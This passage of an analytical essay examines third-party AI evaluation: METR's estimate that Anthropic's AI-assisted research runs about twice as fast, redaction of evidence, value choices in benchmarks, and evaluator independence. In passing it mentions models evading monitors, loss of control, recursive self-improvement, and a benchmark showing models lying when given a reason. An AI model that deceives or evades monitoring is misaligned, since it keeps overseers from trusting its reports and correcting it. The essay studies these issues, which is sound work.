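METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 involved most of these problems. Anthropic uses its AI models to help develop the next ones, and a company whose models greatly speed up that work might build dangerous systems before it has safeguards for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Progress in the models' abilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to inputs such as more computing power. This appears to be the early warning threshold that METR thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed.

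In August, Anthropic publicly rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, detected "noticeably less conviction" than before, partly because the models had outgrown the company's best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic also said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not think it was yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less definite in the private version it gave METR. Its central estimate of the speedup there was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested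 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The threshold formula helps explain why this wording matters. With a central estimate just below two, the chance of having exceeded two was perhaps a little under half. Saying "not yet" is reasonable if a false alarm and a missed alarm are about equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. But people set up early warnings because they think missing the danger would be much worse than preparing too soon. If missing it is 9 times as bad, they should warn at 10%. Anthropic could reply that it was only reporting its best estimate. In that case the private wording was the better report, because it gave readers both the estimate and the doubt.

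METR gave its own answer on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

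One part of the evidence was a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR had to choose which analysis to put first, and Douglas expects to find values in decisions of this sort. By publishing the alternatives, METR let readers see how much the estimate depended on that choice.

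METR could agree that catastrophic risk was low and still think that Anthropic might have crossed the warning threshold, because the two judgements concern different events and mistakes about them have different consequences. A warning calls for more preparation, so a modest probability is enough to justify it. However, METR does not attach a number to either "low" or "plausible". An evaluator with a 1% threshold and one with a 10% threshold might both call a risk low and mean different things.

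At least one disagreement between METR and Anthropic has been about the quality of evidence rather than how to weigh errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its models, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm should accept those criticisms as readily as someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

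The summary line of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) leaves out the hedges. It describes Anthropic as developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year" and gives no range.

### Publishing the evidence

Cotra had proposed a way around such problems in September. She argued for evidence transparency, which means publishing the evidence behind a conclusion. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she wants them to be able to reach their own views on difficult scientific questions without trusting the evaluators' judgement.

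Evidence transparency is a practical form of Jeffrey's reply, but it goes further. Jeffrey's scientist reports a probability and leaves other people to choose the threshold. Cotra's evaluator also shares the material she used to calculate the probability, so that readers who disagree with how she handled borderline cases can recalculate it. Rudner's answer to Jeffrey then matters much less, because nobody has to accept the evaluator's figure. The evaluator can still state her own conclusion.

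Cotra's own reasons are more practical. AI companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details of their safety work privately, so they learn from one another mainly through what they publish. Publication also lets outside scientists take part, who could be harmed by a loss of control over AI but have much less to gain from going faster. She thinks standards written with their help would balance safety and speed very differently. And if evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

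She concedes that evaluators cannot publish everything. For example, METR described its methods for investigating the Hugging Face attack but did not release its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the events about as well as she could.

Readers of the November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), were in a much weaker position. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic had a contractual right to remove material before publication, and said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It used that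 right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Readers therefore had to trust METR's interpretation, which Cotra had wanted to spare them. If the missing evidence had been a single clear measurement, they would have had to trust only that METR had reported it accurately. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

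Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, but she concluded from the public one that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The published test scores give her some independent support for the first condition, that progress has doubled. For the second, that AI is the cause, she relies on METR, and she says that METR's reasons for believing it "have been redacted."

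Other readers have disputed that second point. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive would buy more computing power for their experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments are a separate expense. In Tadepalli's model, AI itself accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. He may be wrong, and METR may have seen evidence that answers his argument, but outsiders can't tell from the report.

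Some readers built on METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if METR's estimates were right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to print. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The inference may be right, but readers who already trust METR will find it more convincing than those who do not. Mowshowitz also suggested that Congress should obtain the full report.

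Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review of another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic redact anything or veto publication. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR said its spring report on four companies left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The November assessment went deeper into commercially valuable secrets, so the best evidence companies give evaluators may also be the hardest to publish.

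Redacting evidence is a decision about which errors to risk. Removing too little may help Anthropic's competitors go faster, which would cost the company money and could also make AI development more dangerous, while removing too much may keep the public from noticing a mistake in METR's reasoning. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on grounds of this kind. The reasons may well be good, but the company weighing the two errors was METR's client and had a financial interest in the outcome.

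### Whose values should set the threshold

Although the evaluator knows the evidence best, knowing how an AI system behaves does not make her an authority on how much risk other people should bear, or on how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If she works for an organisation whose mission is to prevent catastrophes, she may well have chosen the job because she thinks missed dangers are especially bad. If her verdicts relied on her own weighting of the two errors, people who disagree with her could dismiss them as an expression of her values, even when her probabilities were excellent.

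The client has a worse claim to set the threshold. A company bears much of the loss when a false alarm delays its model, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. Suppose a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm when everyone's losses are counted, and the company would suffer all of the loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger. For the company, a missed danger would be only 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm, so it would set the threshold at about 9% instead of 1%. Its managers could be honest about the evidence and still release a system that everyone else would want them to hold back.

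This leaves the public, who would suffer most from a missed danger. They would also lose from false alarms, for instance if a delayed model could have helped to develop a medicine. But people disagree about the ratio, and no evaluator can poll them before every verdict. Democracies usually handle such disagreements by giving the decision to a body that voters can influence. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar decision that now falls to European regulators, which is when to make a company carry out an evaluation. EU law requires that the burden not clearly outweigh the benefit. The paper calls for better ways of measuring both, but accepts that striking the balance "requires a scientifically grounded normative judgment." Its lead authors work for the European AI Office, so they are describing their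 own employer's power. Still, unlike METR, a regulator has to answer to courts and legislators for how it uses that power.

No regulator has set a ratio for most of the risks that AI evaluators study. Evaluators can sometimes avoid choosing one themselves by holding a company to a threshold it has already published. For example, METR can assess whether Anthropic met its own conditions without deciding whether those conditions are strict enough. That question is mostly factual, but Anthropic's policy contains the word "plausibly", so somebody has to decide how probable something must be to count as plausible.

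When there is no published threshold, an evaluator can give the probability and the ratio at which her verdict would change. For example, she could write, "We put the risk at 5%, so you should object to release if you think a missed danger is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm." People with opposite values can use this sentence, because it separates the evaluator's estimate of the risk from the reader's judgment of the ratio. But if the evidence for the 5% is secret, the reader has to take that figure on trust, and a mistake in it could change her decision as easily as a change in her values.

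## Whether the choice of questions and the use of results are neutral

An evaluator who reports a 5% risk and lets readers set their own threshold has still chosen which risk to estimate. She also has little control over what people do with her estimate. People who call technical safety work value-neutral often answer that evaluators only measure, and that safety methods are tools whose users are responsible for what they do with them.

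### Values in the question and in the answer

Long before Lacey, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that researchers' values may guide which questions they ask but not the answers they reach. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, he defined value judgements as practical evaluations of things as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. He accepted that social scientists select their problems by "value-relevance", which roughly means that they study what matters to them, but he held that they must solve those problems "non-evaluatively". He was exasperated that critics raised the choice of subject "in all seriousness" as an objection, since he had never denied that values influence it.

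In an earlier essay, *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber admitted that every analysis of culture starts from a "one-sided" viewpoint, because reality is endless and a researcher has to choose some part of it as worth knowing. He still held that a correct proof should convince someone who rejects the ideals behind the question, or at least that the researcher should aim for that. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models does fairly well on this test, because an investor who wants faster progress could accept the same figure and welcome it.

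Weber also thought unusual values could help a researcher. When a jurist argued that no anarchist should teach law, Weber replied that an anarchist could be a good legal scholar and might notice problems in assumptions everyone else took for granted. For the same reason, an evaluator who wants AI development to stop might notice weaknesses in a test that her colleagues miss.

### Which hazards to study

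An evaluator with a month to examine a new model could ask whether it helps people make a biological weapon or break into a bank, whether it evades its monitors, whether it rejects qualified job applicants because of their ethnicity, or how many accountants it could replace. Each question can have an impartial answer, but the answers don't determine which question she should take first. She might try to rank the hazards by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity, but that requires comparing deaths with lost careers and unfair treatment, which is a value judgement.

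AI ethics and AI safety researchers have tended to choose different questions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers had long studied injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI systems' abilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The method probably exaggerates the divide a little, because the ethics papers all came from two conferences and many of the safety papers came from a list of organisations that included METR, Transluce and the UK AI Security Institute. However, the sampling is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

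Careful answers to a narrow set of questions can mislead people. A company might commission an excellent test for biological weapons but none for discrimination, then advertise its model as "independently tested". Weber saw the same problem in lecture halls, where he wrote that a teacher can push a political preference especially forcefully by seeming to remove all value judgements and "letting the facts speak for themselves". He considered this the worst abuse of all.

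The number of questions matters too. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless model, and the tests are independent. If an evaluator runs 20 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She could score every test impartially and still make the hazard she cares about look worse than the others by searching harder for it. So evaluators should report how hard they looked for each hazard, including the tests that found nothing.

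Weber's own journal had a similar problem. It invited contributors of every political view, but most of its regulars wanted to improve the lives of workers, and this gave the journal what he called a "character". He did not think this made its articles unscientific, but he thought it would threaten free inquiry if the editors purposely chose contributors from one side. An organisation that studies loss of control will presumably attract people who worry about it, so it too has a character. It could let a sceptic propose some of the tests, so that this shared worry does not determine what counts as a finding.

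### The renaming of the safety institutes

Governments also choose which hazards to assess, and in 2025 Britain and the United States publicly changed their choices. In February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes like fraud, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and help protect American technology from burdensome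 regulation abroad.

The institutes' international network also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network says it has "re-focused" on the science behind evaluations to "build trust and support confident adoption" of AI. People who oppose the rapid spread of AI would not regard confident adoption as a neutral purpose, although the new name suggests a body that only measures. The network itself tells evaluators in its guidance that their purpose will shape every later decision, from which benchmarks they use to how they score and report the results.

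A new name is weak evidence that an institute's work has changed. Kyle said the British institute's work would not change, and it still studies loss of control. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the institute has a £15 million project to fund research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The explicit instructions are better evidence of a change. Elected politicians had changed their minds about which harms a government testing body should look for, as they were entitled to do, but no experiment had shown that biased AI systems do less harm than ministers used to think.

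An example from CAISI shows what this can do to the results. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the centre to examine Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That September CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The count may well be right, and CAISI put the same questions to both countries' models, which was impartial. But it published no matching count of misleading claims that suit the American government, so its result doesn't show which country's models are more truthful in general. (Whether officials can also resist political pressure over their answers is a separate question.)

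### What "safe" and "misaligned" mean

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples, in contrast to thin concepts like "right" and "bad". "Safe" appears to be thick, because someone who calls a model safe describes how it behaves and also judges the remaining danger acceptable.

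People disagree about which dangers the word "safety" covers. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) objects to using it only for the risk of human extinction, because this implies that discrimination by AI in policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. It also warns that "misalignment" can work as a euphemism. A lender that would hate to admit its software refuses loans to black customers might admit that the software is "misaligned" with its values.

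*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) identifies another confusion in measures of alignment, between system requirements and safety requirements. A system requirement states what a system is supposed to do, whereas engineers derive a safety requirement from an assessment of the harm the system might cause. Measures of alignment treat a system as safe if it does what its makers intended. By that standard, a drone that kills exactly the people its operator selects is safe, even though it is a danger to the people on the ground.

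Smart and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined "values". The papers relied heavily on people's preferences as a substitute for values, often in the form of choices between two answers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that papers often don't make clear which behaviour is being aligned, which population counts and why, or how far the results apply beyond the data.

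One remedy is to put the value judgement into an "if" clause. An evaluator could write, "If refusing at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons makes a model safe, this model is safe." Readers who reject that definition of safety can still accept the sentence. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defended a similar distinction between "appraising" something by an ideal one endorses and "estimating" how far it has the features the ideal requires.

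In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova doubts that this keeps values out of science. She studies "mixed claims", empirical claims that include at least one term whose definition depends on a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" and "This model is safer than the last one" are both mixed claims. Someone still has to choose the definition in the "if" clause. Scientists can't simply adopt the community's definition, because its members disagree, and they can't test every definition, because there are too many. They also can't ask a philosopher to choose one at the start and then leave, because similar choices keep coming up throughout the research.

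Her last point applies well to AI, where the 99% figure would depend on how graders classified borderline answers, such as a warning that biological weapons are evil followed by half of a correct recipe. But AI evaluators can avoid the disputed word, which researchers on well-being may not be able to do. They can report that the model gave no usable step in 198 of 200 attempts and describe the two failures. Weber similarly thought it best to drop the term "adaptation", which his colleagues used both to explain customs and to praise them. He pointed out that the few Native Americans living near the Great Salt Lake had been as well adapted, in the biological sense, as the many Mormons who came later.

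When evaluators do need the word "safe", Alexandrova's rules for mixed claims would help. She asks scientists to bring out the value judgements hidden in their measures, check whether the conclusion survives disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned. A new model that gives less help with weapons and discriminates less than the old one is safer on either definition. If it gives less help with weapons but discriminates more, the evaluator should report both results and not call it "safer".

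### The charge of presumed neutrality

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use the term "Presuming Value-Neutrality" for the common mistake of presenting a research goal as purely technical when political, social or ethical considerations are part of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the paper's main target, because people who define it have to decide which abilities are worth having. One of the paper's examples is "universal intelligence", a mathematical definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores an agent by the rewards it earns across all computable environments. The definition is precise, but it depends on a decision to give simpler environments more weight.

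In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) build their argument on the history of intelligence testing. They recall that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon made the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties. Psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence includes. Some hoped to avoid the dispute by studying *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* helps only at the most general level. Psychologists still have to decide which narrower abilities to measure and which tasks to include, and they can't use statistics to determine which abilities matter.

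The same problem affects scores that combine several AI benchmarks. Suppose model A gets 80 in coding and 40 in medicine, while model B gets 60 and 65. If both subjects count equally, B wins by 62.5 to 60. If coding counts for three-quarters of the score, A wins by 70 to 61.25. The ranking depends on how much somebody values medicine relative to coding, even if every answer is graded fairly.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that value-neutral benchmarks are "neither possible nor desirable", and their examples support this if neutrality means having no values in the design. But they also allow a limited form of neutrality. Alexandrova describes one such form, a version of Lacey's impartiality that applies only after people have made the value decisions about measures, methods and how much evidence to require. A value-laden question can therefore still have an impartial answer. In the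 example, the evaluator may favour coding when she sets the weights, but she may not change A's score of 40 in medicine because she likes the company that built it.

The reply is correct, but it gives evaluators less protection than they might hope. Alexandrova thinks scientists can be impartial in this way and still impose a definition that the people concerned have good reason to reject, or fail to notice that they chose one. A popular benchmark also affects what developers build next. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li warn that benchmarks and types of model can reinforce one another, so a choice one team made for convenience may direct much of the field.

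Saying "we only measure" can also be a way to avoid an argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe researchers who refuse to discuss the differences between AI safety and AI ethics "under the banner of neutrality", for instance by responding to hard questions with a call to focus on technical work. An evaluator who is asked why she tests for cyberattacks and not for discrimination could explain that she has cybersecurity skills, or that she expects cyberattacks to do more harm, but the accuracy of her measurements doesn't explain her choice.

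### Safety methods as tools

The other claim concerns what happens after the research. People who defend it could argue as follows:

1. A safety method works in the same way for everyone who uses it.
2. People are responsible for what they choose to do with a tool.
3. So researchers who develop safety methods are not responsible for what other people do with them.

The first premise is true of many methods but shows little. A prison lock works the same way for every jailer, but it still favours jailers over prisoners. The second premise is also plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because two people can share responsibility for the same act. A chemist who sells poison to a man who has said he wants to kill his wife can't defend herself by saying that he chose to use it. Researchers usually know much less about their future users than this chemist knows about her customer, and their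 responsibility depends partly on what they could have foreseen.

Much safety research aims to make AI systems do what they are told, which helps whoever gives the orders. A hospital and a secret police force both want AI agents that follow instructions reliably. The police might benefit even more, since human officers sometimes warn the people they are supposed to arrest or refuse to fire on a crowd. Techniques that stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas could also stop it from discussing a massacre that a government wants people to forget.

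Researchers can reply that a system nobody controls might be worse for everyone, including the dissidents. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the system is to do serious harm on its own and on who would command it if the method worked. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill most people will want the method even if some of its users are cruel. Someone who considers that very unlikely, and who lives under a dictatorship, could reasonably wish nobody had invented it. The two might agree about how well the method works and still disagree about whether to publish it.

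Safety work can also speed up the use of AI. Smart and colleagues began their review with four influential alignment papers, all on learning from human preferences or feedback. This approach, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, made language models less offensive and also much more pleasant to use, and so easier to sell. Smart and colleagues quote another critic's complaint that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". Paul Christiano, who helped develop the approach, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that other people would have developed something similar before long, and that the work had sped up AI only modestly. Nobody can rerun history to check this, but he was right to consider what would have happened without the research.

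Faster adoption can cancel out the benefit of a safety method. Suppose a company runs 100 AI systems, each with a 4% chance of a serious accident in a year, so it should expect 4 accidents a year. A new method halves the risk of each system to 2%. If the company is so reassured that it runs 300 systems, it should expect 6. A method that halves the risk increases the expected number of accidents whenever it more than doubles the number of systems in use. The 200 extra systems may do enough good to justify the 2 extra accidents, but someone who says that the method "makes AI safer" has left out its effect on how many systems are run.

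Evaluations could have the same effect, since a favorable report may persuade nervous customers to buy. However, customers sometimes buy without one. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligned them with human values, though nobody had independently evaluated the method. An evaluator might have confirmed the claim or given the Parliament a reason to hesitate.

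### Safetywashing

Some apparent progress in safety may be ordinary progress in capability. To examine this possibility, Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), combined dozens of models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. Their statistical method was much like the one psychologists use to find *g*, the general factor of intelligence. They checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks tracked this capability score.

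On many benchmarks, safety scores closely tracked general capability. For example, TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, and models with greater general capability did better on it. A company could therefore build a larger model, do no extra safety work and announce an improvement in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Other benchmarks showed a different pattern. For example, more capable models tended to do worse on a test that counted dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking as unsafe.

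A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If larger models really repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever the cause. But the correlation undermines the case for crediting a developer or a donor with the improvement, because it would probably have come anyway. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on goals they could separate from general ability.

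Some of the same researchers tried this in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. They asked a model a question plainly to find out what it believed, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to lie. A model that is mistaken but gives the same answer both times counts as honest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and a test that scored only accuracy would not have shown this. So safetywashing is partly a problem of poor measurement, which better evaluators can fix. But they can't decide by measurement alone whether honesty deserves a benchmark more than fairness does.

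### Rogaway on cryptography and power

Cryptographers have had a similar dispute. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, written two years after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its partners, Rogaway (2015) accused his colleagues of treating their field as a politically neutral game of puzzles. He argued that politics is about who has power, and that cryptography rearranges power because it determines who can do what, such as who can read a message. This is true even when the cryptographer only wants to prove a theorem. Rogaway calls this "implicit politics", as opposed to the "overt politics" of campaigning. A physicist who helped build the atomic bomb but never signed a petition would still have done immensely political work.

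Rogaway also argues on moral grounds that researchers must do more than avoid doing harm themselves and should try to promote the social good. His reasons are that the work of scientists and engineers changes society, that it can do so for better or worse, and that it is so obscure that outsiders need the researchers' perspective on it. He concedes that people often can't foresee how others will use their work, and that the division into good and ill can be simplistic.

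Identity-based encryption, one of his examples, shows how a technical choice can shift power. With ordinary public-key encryption, people generate their own secret keys. Identity-based encryption conveniently lets anyone send an encrypted message using only the recipient's name or email address, but a central authority issues all the secret keys and could read everyone's messages. Both systems keep strangers from reading messages, but the identity-based one also requires users to trust the authority.

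Rogaway also thinks that politics can decide which problems a field considers serious. In 1981 David Chaum published a way to hide who is sending email to whom, and in 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a rigorous theory of encryption. By 2015 the two papers had similar numbers of citations, 4,481 and 3,818. But when Rogaway took the ten most cited papers that cited each one and listed where they had appeared, the two lists had no venue in common. Chaum's followers worked mostly outside the main cryptography conferences. Rogaway rejects the explanation that Chaum's approach was less rigorous, because Chaum's problem could be treated rigorously too, although the first formal definition took more than 20 years to appear. AI evaluators might make a similar mistake by confusing the hazards that are easy to score with the hazards that matter. The international network warns that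 automated grading can push them towards whatever a machine can score easily.

The argument about power also applies to methods for controlling AI, perhaps even more directly. A researcher who designs a monitoring system has to decide who receives its alerts, and this choice affects who has power even if it doesn't change what misbehaviour the system detects. Sending alerts only to the company's managers strengthens the managers. Also sending some to a regulator or to the people the AI system affects gives those recipients some power over the company.

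AI safety research also differs from cryptography. Encryption mostly protects people who are communicating, including some criminals, from eavesdroppers, so a cryptographer can often predict which side her work will help. The effect of a method that makes AI obedient depends much more on who owns the system. Rogaway could ask his colleagues to build tools that ordinary people could use against surveillance, but a safety researcher who opposes the power of large AI companies may still need their models to do her work. And if a method prevents an AI system from escaping everyone's control, it could save the powerful and the weak alike, so asking which of them gained would miss most of the benefit.

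For evaluators, the argument is mainly about access to information. Two evaluators might find the same weakness in a company's safeguards and measure it equally well. One reports it only to the company, so customers and regulators do not learn of it. The other also publishes it once the company has had time to fix it. Their findings are equally impartial, but only the second evaluator lets outsiders act on them.

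## Independence: money, access and personal ties

An evaluator who publishes a weakness in a company's safeguards may annoy people who pay her, decide whether she can test the next model, or could offer her a job, and some of them may be her friends. Evaluators make many small decisions that the evidence doesn't settle, and these ties can bias those decisions in the company's favour even when the evaluator makes all of them in good faith.

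Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, for dangerous and harmless models alike. An evaluator accepts every pass, but after a fail she runs the test again, to be fair to the company, and reports the second result. Dangerous models now pass 19% of the time instead of 10%, because a tenth of them pass the first run and a tenth of the other 90% pass the second. Harmless models fail only 1% of the time. She should have rechecked the passes too, even though she has falsified nothing and rechecking an alarming result looks like good practice.

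### Where the pressure comes from

Payment is the most familiar source of pressure. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit rating agencies that suggest this incentive affects ratings. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

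The hope of future access can influence an evaluator even if she takes no money, and good motives may strengthen that influence. If she thinks next year's models will be much more dangerous, she may soften a criticism now so that the company will let her test them. An auditor who takes a bribe knows he is doing wrong, but she could sincerely believe that softening the criticism is the responsible choice.

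Job prospects create a similar pressure. AI companies are likely future employers for evaluators, and they usually pay more than nonprofits. An evaluator who might apply to one in two years already has a reason not to antagonise it, even without an offer. This pressure doesn't always favour leniency, since a company might also want to hire whoever found its worst faults. A definite offer that includes shares is more serious, because the evaluator could gain financially from a good verdict.

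Friendship affects whom an evaluator believes. She may more readily accept that a worrying result is only a bug in the test if she hears it from a friend at the company than from a stranger. She may be right to, since she knows how careful her friend is. Embedded evaluators will presumably make such friends even if they arrive with none, because they spend months working beside the people whose safeguards they examine.

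Shared belief can have the same effect on people who have never met. Evaluators and the safety staff of AI companies often agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, and this could bias a verdict in either direction. An evaluator might read an ambiguous transcript as a sign of danger because she expects danger. She might also trust a company whose chief executive shares her fears more than one whose chief executive mocks them, even if the evidence about their models is the same. A financial disclosure form would reveal neither bias. Excluding everyone with an opinion about the risks would leave few competent evaluators.

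### Two policies on money

METR refuses money from AI companies, according to its account of its funding, while Apollo Research asks the companies it works for to pay, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), also tells staff to write down every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

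| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | None | A fair market fee that never depends on the result |
| Other money from AI companies | No company funding, and no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Free use of models | Accepts "significant free tokens" | Its published norms do not mention this |
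| Staff with conflicts | Applies the test of the reasonable outsider, reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company from that evaluation |

Under METR's policy, no company can punish it by withholding a fee. The policy also lets METR do work that no company would buy, and METR calls independent funding "crucial" for pursuing the research it finds most promising. But a donor who gives out of fear of AI may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a dull one. METR therefore still depends on people who might prefer one result, though they have less contact with the evaluators than a client would.

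Refusing developers' money does not remove an evaluator's need for permission to test their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The free tokens are harder to defend. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and developers charge customers by the token. Gyges objects that METR refuses the companies' cash but accepts their main product, which he thinks is worth millions of dollars. Tokens that METR spends on testing the donor's own model seem harmless, because they don't enrich METR. However, METR says it also uses tokens for "research, and engineering", where they save it money. METR could answer most of this objection by publishing what the tokens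 are worth and paying for those it uses on its own projects.

Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair wage, as they do in larger, well-established industries. Under its policy, the company that creates a risk pays to have it examined, and an evaluator can grow with demand instead of searching for donors. A fee is also easy to recognize as payment, whereas free tokens are easy to overlook. Apollo says this arrangement is suitable for now and that other mechanisms may be promising once the field matures.

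Even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, its future fees might. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 per evaluation and could do four more for the same company. If a harsh report lowers the chance of that further work from 90% to 60%, the evaluator loses an expected 0.3 × $800,000, or $240,000. This is more than the fee for the current job, even though no contract mentions the result. Apollo could reduce the problem by limiting how much of its income comes from any one company.

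The rules for staff differ as well. Apollo's is easy to apply but narrow, because it would miss a close friend of the company's safety chief who owned no shares. METR's covers friendship, marriage and past employment, but METR has to guess whether a reasonable outsider would object, and it has an interest in guessing that they would not.

Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Hardly any evaluator could be operationally independent in the strict sense, because those who study unreleased models depend on the developer for access to them.

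### METR's pilot with four companies

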